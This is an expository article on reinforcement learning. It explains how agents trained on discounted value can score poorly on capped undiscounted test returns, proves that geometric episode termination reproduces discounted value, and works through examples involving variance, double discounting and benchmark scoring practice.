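# Geometric termination and the metric gap between discounted training and undiscounted test scores in reinforcement learning

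## What do discounting, episodes and the metric gap mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward over time. Most agents learn to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward counts for less the later it arrives. But researchers usually score them on the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode of limited length. Behaviour that maximises the discounted sum may not earn the highest score. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting loss of performance the metric gap.

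### The parts of a task

The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward (a number the agent receives at each step) and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

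*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) illustrates the model with a corridor of five cells, in which the agent can move up or down. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The two end cells are terminal states, so the interaction ends when the agent enters either one. Mathematically, a terminal state leads only to itself and gives no further reward. An episode is the sequence of steps from the start to a terminal state.

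An agent that keeps moving back and forth between the inner cells would never finish, so experimenters choose a step cap, a fixed number of steps after which they cut the episode off. Unlike the terminal state, the cap isn't part of the task. Suppose the agent starts in the middle cell and the cap is three steps. Going straight down takes two steps and earns 1. Stepping up first makes the trip four steps long, so the episode is cut off before the agent earns anything.

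### Three ways to add up rewards

Let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$, counting from zero. The return of an episode that lasts $T$ steps is the plain sum

$$G = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{T-1}.$$

Many texts, Murphy's among them, also use "return" for the discounted sum. It is safer to keep the two apart and to call the expected discounted sum under a policy $\pi$ its discounted value:

$$v_\gamma(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right].$$

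The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35 of its undiscounted value. The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. This sum, called the effective horizon, roughly measures how far ahead the agent looks. It is 10 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$.

In the corridor, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and no cap, going straight down from the middle is worth 0.9 and the detour is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so discounting favours the shorter route. At $\gamma = 1$ both routes are worth 1, so the agent has no incentive to take the shorter one. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, so both moves from the middle cell have a value of 0.

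The third measure is the average reward, or gain, the long-run expected reward per step:

$$g(\pi) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right].$$

Average reward suits tasks that never end. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) give routing internet packets and cooling a data centre as examples in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. They describe average reward as the one-step reward averaged over states, weighting each state by the share of time the agent spends there.

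These measures can disagree completely, even on a tiny problem. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, presents a task in which the agent makes only one decision, choosing among three routes at the start. After a delay, each route gives a constant reward at every step forever.

| Route | Reward per step | Unpaid steps at the start | Return over 5 steps | Discounted value at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Average reward |
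|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 6 | 16.2 | 2 |
| Second | 10 | 5 | 0 | 59.0 | 10 |
| Third | 11 | 6 | 0 | 58.5 | 11 |

The first route is best by capped return, the second by discounted value and the third by average reward. The best route therefore depends on the measure and on any cap or discount factor it uses.

### How an agent learns a discounted value

A value function gives the discounted value of starting in each state and following a given policy. An action-value function $Q(s,a)$ gives the discounted value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. An agent that knew the optimal $Q$ could act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

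Q-learning, a standard algorithm for finding these values, starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every step. If action $a$ in state $s$ brought reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right],$$

where the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. The target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, contains the agent's own estimate for the next state. This use of one estimate to correct another is bootstrapping, and it spares the agent from waiting until the end of an episode to learn anything. When the agent keeps a separate entry for every state and action, tries each of them again and again without limit, and shrinks the step size at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the optimal discounted values.

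An agent that bootstraps should also treat a terminal state differently from a step cap. Nothing more can happen after a terminal state, so the target is $r$ alone. The task could have continued past a step cap, so the agent should bootstrap from the last state as it would from any other. Van Seijen and colleagues point out that an agent trained this way in episodes of only 12 steps can still learn the optimal policy for the infinite discounted sum.

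### Where the discount factor comes from

Kaelbling and colleagues list three readings of $\gamma$: an interest rate, the probability of living another step, and a mathematical trick to keep an infinite sum finite. The first two describe the world and the third describes a method. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) base *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* on this difference.

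Discounting is called inherent when $\gamma$ is part of the task's specification. The plainest case is money, where a discount factor of $\gamma$ corresponds to an interest rate of $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ per step, so $\gamma = 0.95$ means about 5.3%. The other case is a process that may stop for reasons outside the agent's control, such as an engine failure or a person switching off a robot. If the process stops after each step with the same probability, $1-\gamma$, the expected undiscounted sum of rewards equals the discounted value. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a single constant $\gamma$ misdescribes a process whose chance of stopping depends on the state or action, as with a robot that breaks down more often when it runs fast.

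Discounting is artificial when $\gamma$ comes from the solution method rather than the task. A point in a video game is worth the same whenever the player scores it, yet agents that learn such games still discount, for good technical reasons. The discounted sum stays finite however long the interaction lasts. Each full round of exact updates shrinks the largest error in the value estimates by at least the factor $\gamma$, which guarantees convergence when $\gamma$ is below 1. Discounting can also reduce the random variation in what the agent learns from, though it introduces some bias. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, holds that the discount factor should ideally come from the task, but reports the common observation that neural-network agents perform much more stably with a lower one, even when the objective includes no discounting.

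In motion planning, the cost of a plan is usually a physical quantity such as time or energy. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) object that an arbitrary discount factor has little meaning there, and they recommend optimising the true cost. One way to tell the two kinds of discounting apart is to ask whether $\gamma$ would stay the same if the designer switched to another algorithm. A $\gamma$ that represents an interest rate would, but one chosen to keep a neural network's training stable might well change.

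The distinction matters because an artificial $\gamma$ can change which policy is best, not only the speed of learning. Naik and colleagues show this with a choice between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 after five steps. The immediate reward is the better choice when $\gamma$ is small, and the later one is better when $\gamma$ is large enough. A designer who adjusts $\gamma$ for stability may therefore unintentionally change the problem the agent is solving.

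### The metric gap

Van Seijen and colleagues put this in a form that allows measurement. For them a task is a Markov decision process together with a performance metric $F$, the quantity by which the experimenter scores a policy. The learning metric $F_l$ is the quantity that the agent optimises. In the usual case these are

$$F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} r_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right], \qquad F_l(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right],$$

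where $h$ is the step cap. $F$ is thus the expected return within the cap, the kind of score that, as Castro (2025) notes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, papers on Atari games report without any $\gamma$ in it. $F_l$ is the discounted value. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximises $F$, and $\pi_l^*$ the policy that maximises $F_l$. The metric gap is the difference between their scores, with both measured by $F$:

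$$\Delta_F = F(\pi^*) - F(\pi_l^*).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a cap of 5 steps, $\pi^*$ takes the first of the three routes and scores 6, while $\pi_l^*$ takes the second and scores 0. The gap is 6 because discounted training gives too much weight to rewards that arrive after the cap. With a cap of 100 steps, $\pi^*$ takes the third route and scores 1,034, while $\pi_l^*$ still takes the second and scores 950. The gap is now 84 because the same discount factor gives too little weight to later rewards. The gap closes only when $\gamma$ falls below about 0.58 under the 5-step cap, or rises above about 0.91 under the 100-step cap.

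The two optimal policies may also differ in whether they depend on the time left. With a deadline, the best action can change as time runs out. Dewanto and Gallagher mention the basketball shot from beyond half court, which makes sense only in the final seconds. The infinite discounted sum has no deadline, so some policy that ignores the clock is always optimal for it. Van Seijen and colleagues regard this as the main advantage of the discounted objective, since such a policy is considerably simpler to learn. But because the policy ignores the clock, in some tasks no discount factor brings the gap to zero.

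Both terms in the definition refer to optimal policies. Nothing in it concerns how well, how fast or from how much data an agent learns. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy that a real agent ends up with, its shortfall splits in two:

$$F(\pi^*) - F(\hat\pi) = \Delta_F + \left[F(\pi_l^*) - F(\hat\pi)\right].$$

More data and better algorithms bring $\hat\pi$ closer to $\pi_l^*$, so they change only the bracketed term. That term can be negative. In the 5-step version of the three routes, an agent that never discovers the two rich routes takes the first and scores 6, while a perfect learner scores 0.

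Van Seijen and colleagues also separated the two parts by experiment. They built a chain of 50 states in which moving left is the best action everywhere, for any discount factor, and scored a policy 1 if it always moved left and 0 otherwise, so the metric gap is zero by construction. An agent with a separate table entry for each state did well at every $\gamma$. When the agent instead used features that neighbouring states share, its final performance dropped sharply when $\gamma$ was below some threshold, entirely because of the difficulty of learning.

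Conversely, a gap can remain even when learning is perfect, as Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) show in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*. They derive an upper limit on how much total reward an agent loses by minimising its discounted Bellman loss, the mismatch between its value estimates and their bootstrapped targets. Two of the three terms in that limit vanish as the loss goes to zero, but the third, proportional to $1-\gamma$ and to the maximum episode length, remains. The upper limit doesn't prove that a gap exists, so they also give an example of one. An agent receives a reward of $-1$ for moving from state A to state B. From B it can return to A for a reward of $\gamma$, or end the episode for a reward of $-1$. Starting from A, circling forever has a discounted value of $-1$ and leaving has $-1-\gamma$, so the discounted optimum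 is to circle. Without discounting, each round loses $1-\gamma$, so the total from circling falls without limit, while leaving gives a total of $-2$.

Yin and colleagues conclude that this happens however close $\gamma$ is to 1, but in their example this holds because the reward also changes with $\gamma$. If the reward stays at 0.9 and training uses $\gamma = 0.99$, circling is worth about $-5.5$ and leaving about $-2$, so the optimal discounted policy is to leave. The example does show, more narrowly, that an agent can know the discounted values exactly and still get a very poor total.

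If experimenters ended each test episode at random, with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, the average undiscounted score would converge to the discounted value. Dewanto and Gallagher observe that experimenters typically fix the length of their episodes instead, and they warn that random stopping would bring back the risk of a wrongly chosen $\gamma$. Random stopping would make the two measures agree, but both might still fail to capture what the designer of the task wanted.

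## Why does random geometric termination reproduce discounted value?

Suppose an experimenter adds up undiscounted rewards but ends the episode with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, whatever the state or action. The agent always collects the first reward. It collects the second only if the episode continues after the first step, which has probability $\gamma$, and the third only if the episode continues after both of the first two steps, which has probability $\gamma^2$. A reward $t$ steps after the first therefore enters the sum with probability $\gamma^t$, so on average it adds $\gamma^t$ times its size, just as it would under discounting.

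The first of the three routes described earlier gives no reward for two steps and then a reward of 2 per step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an episode continues past the two unrewarded steps with probability 0.81, and an episode that does so has ten rewarded steps on average. The expected return is $0.81 \times 2 \times 10 = 16.2$, which equals the route's discounted value.

### The proof

Let $T$ be the number of steps in the episode, so $T$ is 1 or more. An episode lasts exactly $n$ steps if it survives $n-1$ chances of ending and then ends at the next one. Hence $P(T=n) = \gamma^{n-1}(1-\gamma)$, which is the geometric distribution, and $P(T>t) = \gamma^t$. For the proof, imagine that the task runs on forever and that $T$ only decides which rewards count. Write $\mathbf{1}\{T>t\}$ for a quantity that equals 1 if the episode is long enough to include the reward at step $t$, and 0 otherwise. Then

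$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right] &= \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \mathbf{1}\{T>t\}\, r_t\right] \\
&= \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{T>t\}\, r_t\right] \\
&= \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} P(T>t)\, \mathbb{E}[r_t] \\
&= \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[r_t].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line only rewrites the sum, and the last substitutes the value of $P(T>t)$. Each of the two lines between them needs an assumption.

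Moving the expectation inside an infinite sum is valid when the rewards are bounded. Paternain, Bazerque and colleagues (2018) give the argument in *Stochastic Policy Gradient Ascent in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*. If no reward is larger than $B$ in absolute value, no partial sum is larger than $B \cdot T$, which has the finite mean $B/(1-\gamma)$. The dominated convergence theorem then permits the exchange. Without some limit on the rewards, the identity can fail. For example, if the reward at step $t$ is $\gamma^{-t}/(t+1)$ with alternating sign, the discounted sum converges to about 0.69, but the randomly stopped sum has no expected value because its positive and negative parts both have infinite expectation.

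Splitting $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}\{T>t\}\,r_t]$ into a product requires $T$ to be independent of the states and actions, and so of the rewards. Suppose the robot in the earlier example earns 1 per step when it runs slowly and 2 when it runs fast, and breaks down with probability 0.05 per step at the slow speed and 0.2 at the fast one. Its expected total is 20 if it always runs slowly and 10 if it always runs fast. Replacing both breakdown probabilities with a single discount factor of 0.9 reverses the order, giving 10 for slow and 20 for fast.

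The identity also follows from looking one step ahead. Dewanto and Gallagher represent random stopping as an extra terminal state that gives zero reward and that the process enters with probability $1-\gamma$ from any other state. The undiscounted value of a state is then the immediate reward, plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next ordinary state, plus $1-\gamma$ times zero. The same equation defines discounted value, and with bounded rewards it has only one bounded solution.

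### Where the idea comes from

Dewanto and Gallagher take the identity from Proposition 5.3.1 of Puterman's 1994 textbook *Markov Decision Processes*. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025) also credit an earlier book by Derman (1970). Stopping probabilities date back at least to Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953). In a stochastic game, two players choose moves at the same time, and their choices determine both a payment and the probabilities of the next state. According to *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, Shapley originally required that play end with probability 1. If the chance of stopping is a constant $s$ after every move, the identity turns such a game into an endless one with discount factor $1-s$.

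Shapley's work also gave the first proof that two-player zero-sum stochastic games have equilibrium strategies that do not depend on time, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts. A Markov decision process is the special case in which only one player has a choice of actions. Later authors studied games without stopping, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry lists a 1957 paper by Gillette on games with zero stop probabilities. Total payments in such a game can grow without limit, and the entry gives a payoff based on average reward instead.

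### Counting from zero or from one

Many authors, including Ribera Borrell and colleagues, describe the same stopping rule with a variable $N$ that starts at 0, where $P(N=n) = (1-\gamma)\gamma^n$, and include the reward at step $N$ in the sum. The two conventions are equivalent because $N = T-1$. Combining the random variable from one with the sum from the other causes an error, which is easy to make because software libraries also differ on where a geometric variable starts.

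If the geometric variable $N$ starts at 0 but the sum stops at step $N-1$, the reward at step $t$ counts only when $N>t$, which has probability $\gamma^{t+1}$. The expected sum is then $\gamma$ times the discounted value, which is 10% too low at $\gamma=0.9$ and 1% too low at $\gamma=0.99$. This factor is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change their ranking.

The opposite slip is worse because it can change which option scores higher. If the variable starts at 1 and the sum includes the reward at step $T$, the first two rewards both have weight 1, the next has weight $\gamma$, and so on. Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 1.05 one step later. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the later reward has a discounted value of 0.945, so the immediate one is better. The faulty sum gives both rewards weight 1, so it favours the later one.

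Paternain and colleagues multiply the stopped sum by $1-\gamma$ and state that the mean of the result is the action value. Under their definition of the action value, the factor should not be there. With a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma=0.9$, their estimate averages 1, but the true value is 10. The extra factor shortens the update but doesn't change its direction.

### Other distributions of episode length

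The first three lines of the proof hold for any random episode length $T$, not just a geometric one, that has a finite mean and is independent of the states and actions. The reward at step $t$ gets the weight $P(T>t)$, the probability that the episode is still running. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) builds on this fact. Its motivating case is an online platform where the length of each visit is unknown in advance but follows a predictable distribution.

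| Episode length | Weight of the reward at step $t$ | Chance of lasting one more step |
|---|---|---|
| Always $h$ steps | 1 if $t<h$, otherwise 0 | 1 until the last step, then 0 |
| Geometric | $\gamma^t$ | $\gamma$ at every step |
| Heavy-tailed, with $P(T>t)=1/(t+1)^2$ | $1/(t+1)^2$ | 0.25 at first, rising towards 1 |

A step cap also weights future rewards, but the weight drops to 0 after the cap, while under geometric stopping it declines gradually. A cap of 10 steps and a discount factor of 0.9 both correspond to a mean episode length of 10. But under the cap and discounting respectively, a reward at step 5 has weights of 1 and 0.59, and a reward at step 20 has weights of 0 and 0.12.

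Conversely, any non-increasing weights that start at 1 and converge to zero are the survival probabilities of some random episode length. The drop from one weight to the next is the probability that the episode ends at that step. The weights add up to the mean episode length, so Mandal and colleagues require their sum to be finite. This rules out hyperbolic discounting, where the weight falls roughly as $1/t$, which psychologists often use to describe human impatience.

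Hyperbolic weights can still arise from geometric stopping when the stopping probability is uncertain. If $\gamma$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average of $\gamma^t$ is the hyperbolic weight $1/(t+1)$. Mandal and colleagues cite a 1998 result of this kind by Sozou, who showed that different beliefs about the risk of stopping imply different forms of discounting.

### Why the agent can ignore the clock

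Geometric stopping is memoryless. If an episode has already lasted $t$ steps, the probability that it lasts at least $k$ more is $\gamma^{t+k}/\gamma^t = \gamma^k$, whatever $t$ is. The best expected future return from a state is therefore the same at step 500 as at step 3, so an action that is best at step 3 is still best at step 500. This is why, under discounted value, a task with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is stationary, meaning that it depends on the state and not on the time.

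Only the geometric distribution makes the elapsed time irrelevant in every task, because only it gives the episode a constant chance of surviving each step. Consider again Naik and colleagues' choice between 1 at once and 2 after five steps. Under geometric stopping with $\gamma=0.9$, waiting is worth 1.18 at any time, so the agent should always wait. Under a cap of 10 steps, it should wait early in the episode and take the immediate reward near the end. Under the heavy-tailed distribution in the table, it should do the opposite. At the start, the episode has only a 1 in 36 chance of lasting five more steps, so the agent should take the 1. After 20 steps, that chance is about 0.65 and waiting is worth 1.30, so the agent should wait.

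With a constant $\gamma$, one table of action values serves for every step, but Mandal and colleagues need a separate table for each step up to a cut-off because the factor linking one step to the next changes. Their cut-off grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes for geometric lengths, and much faster, with the cube root, for weights that fall as $1/t^2$.

The argument also requires that the agent not know $T$. A program may draw the length before the episode starts, but if the policy can see it, the problem becomes one with a known deadline. Mandal and colleagues hide the length from the agent, but they define regret as the agent's shortfall against an ideal policy chosen for each episode's actual length. In the choice between a reward of 1 now and 2 later, the ideal policy waits only when the episode will last long enough, and it averages 1.59. An agent that does not know the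 length can average at most 1.18. Even an agent that maximises discounted value perfectly therefore has a regret of 0.41 per episode, which contradicts their lemma that regret under random lengths is never larger than regret under discounting. This does not affect the equivalence of expected rewards.

### Equal on average, but far noisier

Ribera Borrell and colleagues caution that the equivalence holds only in expectation. With a reward of 1 at every step and $\gamma=0.9$, the discounted sum is always exactly 10. The geometrically stopped return equals the episode length $T$, which has mean 10, variance $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2 = 90$ and standard deviation 9.49. One episode in ten ends after a single step, about half last seven steps or fewer, and about 4% last more than 30.

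Estimating this value with a standard error of 1%, or 0.1, would take $90/0.1^2 = 9{,}000$ episodes, or about 90,000 steps. The alternative is to let the episode run and multiply each reward by $\gamma^t$. This sum must also be cut off at some point, and Dewanto and Gallagher give a formula for choosing it. If no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$, the part left out after $\tau$ steps is at most $\gamma^\tau r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. In this example, a single run of $\tau = 44$ steps brings that error below 1%, the same target that takes 9,000 episodes with random stopping. At $\gamma=0.99$, the weighted sum takes 459 steps, while random stopping takes 9,900 episodes, or nearly a million steps.

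Random stopping unavoidably adds noise to the return. For a fixed sequence of rewards, the average of the stopped return over all possible stopping times is the discounted sum of that sequence. The stopped return therefore has all the variance of the discounted sum, plus the variance from random stopping.

Constant rewards are an extreme case because all the noise comes from the stopping. If rewards average zero and vary independently from step to step, the total reward of a stopped episode at $\gamma = 0.9$ has only about 1.9 times the variance of the weighted sum. The stopped episode also takes 10 steps on average, compared with 44 for the weighted sum. For the same total number of steps, random stopping then gives the more precise estimate, because it spends little time on distant rewards that hardly count.

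### Discounting twice

If an experimenter ends episodes geometrically but also keeps the discount factor, a reward at step $t$ is reached with probability $\gamma^t$ and then multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Its expected weight is therefore $\gamma^{2t}$, which makes the effective discount factor $\gamma^2$. At $\gamma=0.9$, the effective discount factor is 0.81 and the effective horizon falls from 10 steps to 5.3. At $\gamma=0.99$, the horizon falls from 100 steps to about 50.

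If a bootstrapping agent treats the last state of a randomly ended episode as terminal and still applies the discount factor $\gamma$, it discounts twice. If it instead bootstraps from that state, as it would at a step cap, the random ending only limits the data it collects, and the discount factor remains $\gamma$. To learn the ordinary discounted value from these episodes, it should treat the ending as terminal and leave out the discount factor.

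Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019) deliberately use the product rule in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies*. They stop the episode with probability $1-\sqrt{\gamma}$ after each step and multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^{t/2}$, so the probability of reaching step $t$ times this weight is exactly $\gamma^t$. The estimate still has the right mean, but a very long episode can no longer make it very large. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, it never exceeds 19.5. In the example with constant rewards, its standard deviation is 5.5 instead of 9.5. Episodes average 19.5 steps instead of 10, but reaching a 1% standard error still takes fewer steps in total, about 58,000 instead of about 90,000.

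### Geometric lengths inside learning algorithms

Zhang and colleagues needed such an estimate for a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the parameters of a policy directly, in the direction that increases its discounted value. Computing that direction from experience takes two ingredients. One is a state drawn from the discounted state distribution,

$$\rho(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t=s),$$

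which gives more weight to states that the agent visits early. The other is an estimate of the action value in that state.

Random stopping supplies both the sampled state and the action value estimate. The factor $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ is the probability that $N=t$, so the algorithm draws $N$, runs the policy for $N$ steps and keeps only the last state, which is an exact sample from $\rho$. This is the third algorithm in *Zeroth-order Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Kumar, Pappas and colleagues, 2020). Dewanto and Gallagher cite it to explain that learning slows down as $\gamma$ approaches 1 because the trajectories get longer. A second run from the sampled state, also of geometric length, gives an unbiased estimate of the action value by the identity proved above.

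The usual practice is to cut every run at a fixed length, which biases the estimate by leaving out all later rewards. Random lengths remove this bias while keeping every run finite. The gain for Zhang and colleagues is mainly theoretical, because unbiased estimates let them apply standard results on stochastic optimisation and prove that their method converges to policies where the gradient is zero. They acknowledge that the method uses data inefficiently. At $\gamma=0.99$, one gradient estimate takes about 300 steps on average, roughly 100 to reach the sampled state and 200 to estimate its action value.

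Kumar and colleagues also use runs of geometric length, which lets them avoid a critic, the learned value function such methods often use. From the sampled state, they start one run with the policy's own action and another with a slightly altered action. They use the difference between the two returns to determine which way to change the policy. They prove that each return has bounded variance if the rewards are bounded. Their method outperformed standard policy gradients in a simulated navigation task with obstacles, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of random lengths from the rest of the design. *Policy Gradient using Weak Derivatives for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise compares two runs of geometric length, and proves that the resulting action-value estimates are unbiased.

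Independence matters here as much as in the proof. Zhang and colleagues draw one length to find the state and a separate one to estimate its value. Kumar and colleagues' pseudocode uses a single draw for both. If the agent never returns to its starting state, the algorithm selects that state only when the draw is 0, so the run that estimates its value always has just one step. With a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma=0.9$, the estimate would be 1, but the true value is 10. Using a second, independent draw for the value estimate would fix this.

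### When the policy affects the ending

In many tasks the agent's behaviour determines when the episode ends, as with the robot that breaks down more often at high speed. The identity still has a counterpart. If the chance of continuing after action $a$ in state $s$ is $\gamma(s,a)$, the reward at step $t$ gets as its weight the product of the continuation probabilities along the way:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma(s_k,a_k)\right) r_t\right].$$

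The weight now stays inside the expectation because it depends on the path the agent took. White (2017) developed a general form of reinforcement learning around discount factors that vary from one transition to the next.

Ribera Borrell and colleagues study episodes that end when the agent first reaches a set of target states. They show that the expected return equals the expected number of steps multiplied by the average reward over the states and actions that occur in an episode. The expected number of steps, $\mathbb{E}[N+1]$ in their notation, is also a factor in the policy gradient when an algorithm computes it from a sample of visited states. Under geometric stopping, this factor is $1/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy, so an algorithm can drop it and use a larger step size to compensate. If the policy affects when episodes end, the factor changes as the agent improves, and dropping it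 unintentionally changes the effective learning rate during training.

Ribera Borrell and colleagues measured the effect in three simulated tasks. In one, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the episode ends only when it reaches the top. The mean number of steps fell from about 10,000 to about 100 during training, so leaving out the factor raised the effective learning rate about a hundredfold. The versions that kept the factor performed significantly better. They also converged faster when controlling a two-jointed robot arm, and roughly twice as fast in a 20-dimensional problem from molecular dynamics. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each version, which makes the comparison fair, but they used only plain gradient ascent. Optimisers that rescale gradients automatically might recover some of the performance lost by leaving out the factor.

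## Why do test scores differ from discounted value?

Experimenters usually score an agent by its average return within the step cap. Compared with discounted value, this score gives more weight to rewards shortly before the cap and none to rewards after it.

### How experimenters score an agent

The source code of Gymnasium, a widely used library of test tasks and the successor to OpenAI Gym, shows the usual procedure. One component counts the steps and ends the episode at a fixed limit, `max_episode_steps`. Another adds up the rewards without discounting and stores the total when the episode ends. By default, it keeps the 100 most recent totals.

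In CartPole, one of the library's standard tasks, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It earns 1 per step until the pole falls, up to a maximum of 500 steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that never drops the pole scores 500 but has a discounted value of only 100. The metric gap is still zero, because never dropping the pole maximizes both measures. However, a failure can reduce the two measures by very different proportions. If the pole falls after 250 steps, the score drops by half, but the discounted value drops by only 8%, to 91.9.

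Researchers average returns over different sets of episodes. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a final score that averages the return over the last several episodes, once learning has levelled off. For Atari games, Castro describes an average over episodes throughout training, so the score also depends on how fast the agent learned.

The cap on episode length often has little to do with the task. Dewanto and Gallagher note that researchers commonly set it far below the total number of training steps so that training yields many episodes. For example, a million training steps with a cap of 1,000 steps per episode give at least a thousand episodes. A cap chosen this way is as artificial as a discount factor chosen for stability, so the capped return isn't necessarily what the task's designer wants either.

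On Atari games, the cap on game length is much longer than the time span that discounting emphasizes. Van Seijen and colleagues point out that the 2015 paper on DQN, the neural-network agent that made these games a standard test, reported undiscounted scores with a limit of five minutes per game. The games run at 60 frames per second and the agent usually acts on every fourth frame, so five minutes allow 4,500 decisions. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting for DQN, half of the total weight on future rewards falls on the next 69 decisions, which take less than five seconds.

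Discounting isn't the only difference between training and scoring on these games. Castro describes two others:

- DQN clips every reward to the range from $-1$ to 1 during training, so the agent can't tell a gain of 1 point from a gain of 1,000.
- Some software libraries end a training episode whenever the player loses a life. Rewards from later lives then drop out of the value that the agent learns, although a score for the whole game includes them. The option is on by default in two popular libraries and off in two others.

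Drawing episode lengths at random would remove neither of these differences.

### What random episode lengths would change

Dewanto and Gallagher argue that test scores are closer to average reward than to discounted value. Geometrically distributed episode lengths would make the average return converge to the discounted value, but a badly chosen $\gamma$ would then distort the score. They suggest that experimenters keep the length fixed because the task itself involves no discounting.

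The average return converges to the discounted value only if the experimenter also removes the old step cap, or at least raises it a long way. If someone adds random stopping to a task but leaves a cap of 500 steps, the cap hardly matters at $\gamma = 0.99$, because only 0.7% of the total discount weight lies beyond step 500. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the share is 61%, so the average return could still be far from the discounted value.

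Random episode lengths would also add the noise described in the previous section. With CartPole's fixed cap, a policy that never drops the pole always scores exactly 500.

### A choice between two rewards

A small example shows both the gap and the risk that Dewanto and Gallagher mention. At the start of an episode, an agent chooses between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 after $k$ steps. The episode is capped at 12 steps, numbered 0 to 11, and rewards after the cap don't count towards the score. The best policy for the score is therefore to wait when $k \le 11$ and to take the 1 otherwise.

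An agent that maximises discounted value waits when $2\gamma^k > 1$, which means

$$k < \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

The right-hand side is 6.6 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 11.2 at $\gamma = 0.94$ and just under 69 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the agent waits for at most 6, 11 and 68 steps respectively. The table gives the resulting returns within the cap.

| Delay $k$ | Best possible return | Return at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Return at $\gamma = 0.94$ | Return at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
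|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 to 11 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 to 68 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 69 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the agent loses a point for delays of 7 to 11 steps because it undervalues a reward it has time to collect. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it loses a point for delays of 12 to 68 steps because it waits for a reward that arrives after the cap.

With $\gamma = 0.94$ the agent chooses correctly for every delay, as it does with any discount factor between about 0.939 and 0.944. But this range depends on the size of the later reward. If that reward is 3 instead of 2, the range is about 0.905 to 0.912, and an agent with $\gamma = 0.94$ wrongly waits for it when $k$ is from 12 to 17. The two ranges don't overlap, so no single discount factor gives the right choice every time in a task that offers later rewards of both sizes at various delays.

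Matching the effective horizon to the cap does not work either. An effective horizon of 12 steps means $\gamma = 11/12$, or about 0.917. If the later reward is 2, the agent then waits at most 7 steps for it, so it loses a point when the delay is 8 to 11 steps.

If the experimenter replaces the cap with geometric termination at $\gamma = 0.9$, and $k = 7$, the episode reaches the later reward of 2 with probability $0.9^7$, or about 0.478. Waiting therefore earns 0.957 on average, so taking the 1 is better, and the agent trained at $\gamma = 0.9$ takes it. Its metric gap under the new score is zero. A user who has 12 steps still loses a point, because random stopping changes the score but not what the user needs.

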